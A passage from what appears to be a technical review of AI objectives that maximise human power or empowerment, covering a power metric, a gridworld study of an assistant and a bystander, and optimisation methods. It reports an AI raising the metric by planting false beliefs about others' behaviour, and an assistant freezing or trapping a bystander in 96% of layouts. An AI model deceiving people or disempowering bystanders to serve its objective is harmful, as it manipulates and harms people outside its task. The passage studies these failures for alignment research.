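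In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a reward for any specific task. But five successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. The experiment included only one person, so P was ξ times that person's power, and the results don't show how the objective divides power between people. Heitzig and Potham also described a version with neural networks but reported no results for it.

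Their other predictions come from analysing small examples. In one, the AI can divide a resource between two people, and a person with a share m gets m² bits. At ξ = 1, giving everything to one person scores higher than an equal split, although it leaves the other with 0 bits instead of 0.25. An equal split scores higher only when ξ is above about 3.5.

In another example, the AI increases power by deceiving people. Two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If they correctly predict each other, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the AI makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P by about 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about others' behaviour.

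In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps a user on a 5-by-5 grid while a bystander pursues separate goals. Boxes can block either person's way. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal, then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

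They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

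The last figure is the clearest evidence of harm. When the user was nearby, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with its plans for the user. In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner.

The middling figures are harder to interpret. Any drop in empowerment counts by definition, and Yang and colleagues describe no minimum size, so random variation alone could produce a drop in about half the layouts even if training had no real effect on the bystander. Four of the eight figures are within two standard errors of 50%. Figures of 27% and 31% suggest that an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment often helps the bystander too.

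Their measure also differs from Heitzig and Potham's. It is the information that a person's first action gives about their position three steps later, estimated by assuming that everyone moves at random afterward. The reward therefore doesn't change as the assistant learns, which makes training easier. But a position can count as empowering even if the trained assistant always blocks the person there.

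Yang and colleagues also tried a joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts with different key and goal positions. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. With this objective, the user earned significantly less reward and the bystander earned significantly more.

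An equal-weight sum is the "total bits" rule that Heitzig and Potham's axioms exclude, because a large enough gain to the user can outweigh any loss to the bystander. Neither group tried a maximin or soft-minimum objective with more than one person. Yang and colleagues' layouts would suit such a test, which could include several bystanders, one of them hard to help, and set ξ to 1, 5 and 20. Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

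### Which methods carry over

Smoothing applies most directly, because P is already a multiple of a soft minimum. With η and ρ both at 1, the AI's value is a plain sum of −2^(−ξ I_h) over people and time. An engineer could use this term as the reward in a standard algorithm such as PPO, recalculating it as the policy changes. High values of ξ are likely to impair training. Xu and colleagues found that training deteriorated when α was above 1, and a ξ of 20 corresponds to an α of 21. They applied alpha-fairness to returns rather than to power in each state, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

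ERAM needs more adaptation. It keeps one list of weights for the whole problem, while P needs a separate list for every state. A second network could produce the weights from the state and change them slowly, which might make the learner less sensitive to noise. But ERAM's convergence proof assumes fixed rewards, so it wouldn't apply here, even at the high temperatures it covers.

Linear programming over occupancy measures fails because power isn't linear in how often the policy visits each state. Randomising can even make everyone worse off. Suppose the AI can prepare one of two rooms for a person who might want to use either. Always preparing the same room guarantees one of the two goals, which gives 0 bits of power. Choosing by a coin flip gives each goal a probability of 1/2, which gives −1 bit. Because the average of two policies can be worse than both, small improvements are no longer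 guaranteed to lead to the best minimum.

Generalised Gini welfare could replace P within each state. It satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle and delay invariance, and it is much less sensitive to errors. Underestimating someone's goals by 10% lowers their estimated power by 0.15 bits and changes the welfare score by at most that amount. But a large enough gain to a powerful person could outweigh any loss to a powerless one, which the limited trade-off axiom forbids.

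The leximin stages guarantee each person a return, so they would need a lifetime measure of power instead of P. Such a measure isn't linear in the occupancy measure either, so each stage would be a hard optimisation problem. A sufficiently high ξ approximates leximin within each state without any stages, but with the sensitivity described above.

Constraints may be more practical. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting an AI assist its user only through actions that aren't expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. An adjustable multiplier, like the one in AdaFair-MARL, could enforce such a rule during training. The rule would address the bystander problem without requiring the assistant to serve everyone equally, though sometimes no action may satisfy it.

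Giving many people their own assistants would create a new difficulty for decentralised methods, because each assistant's reward would depend on the policies of all the others as well as its own. However, an assistant that calculates power from a world model doesn't need people to report how well off they are, so false reports matter less.

At scale, the AI would have to estimate each person's capability to achieve each goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest using one network for everyone and sampling people and goals to estimate the sums. Sampling people works poorly when ξ is high. Suppose one person has 0 bits and a million others have 1 bit each. At ξ = 20, the true P is about −1. A random sample of 1,000 people will miss the powerless person 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of about 0.1. If the sample includes that person, the scaled-up estimate is about −10. Searching for the worst-off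 group, as Eaton and colleagues do, might find such people more reliably, but only if the model includes whatever makes them powerless.
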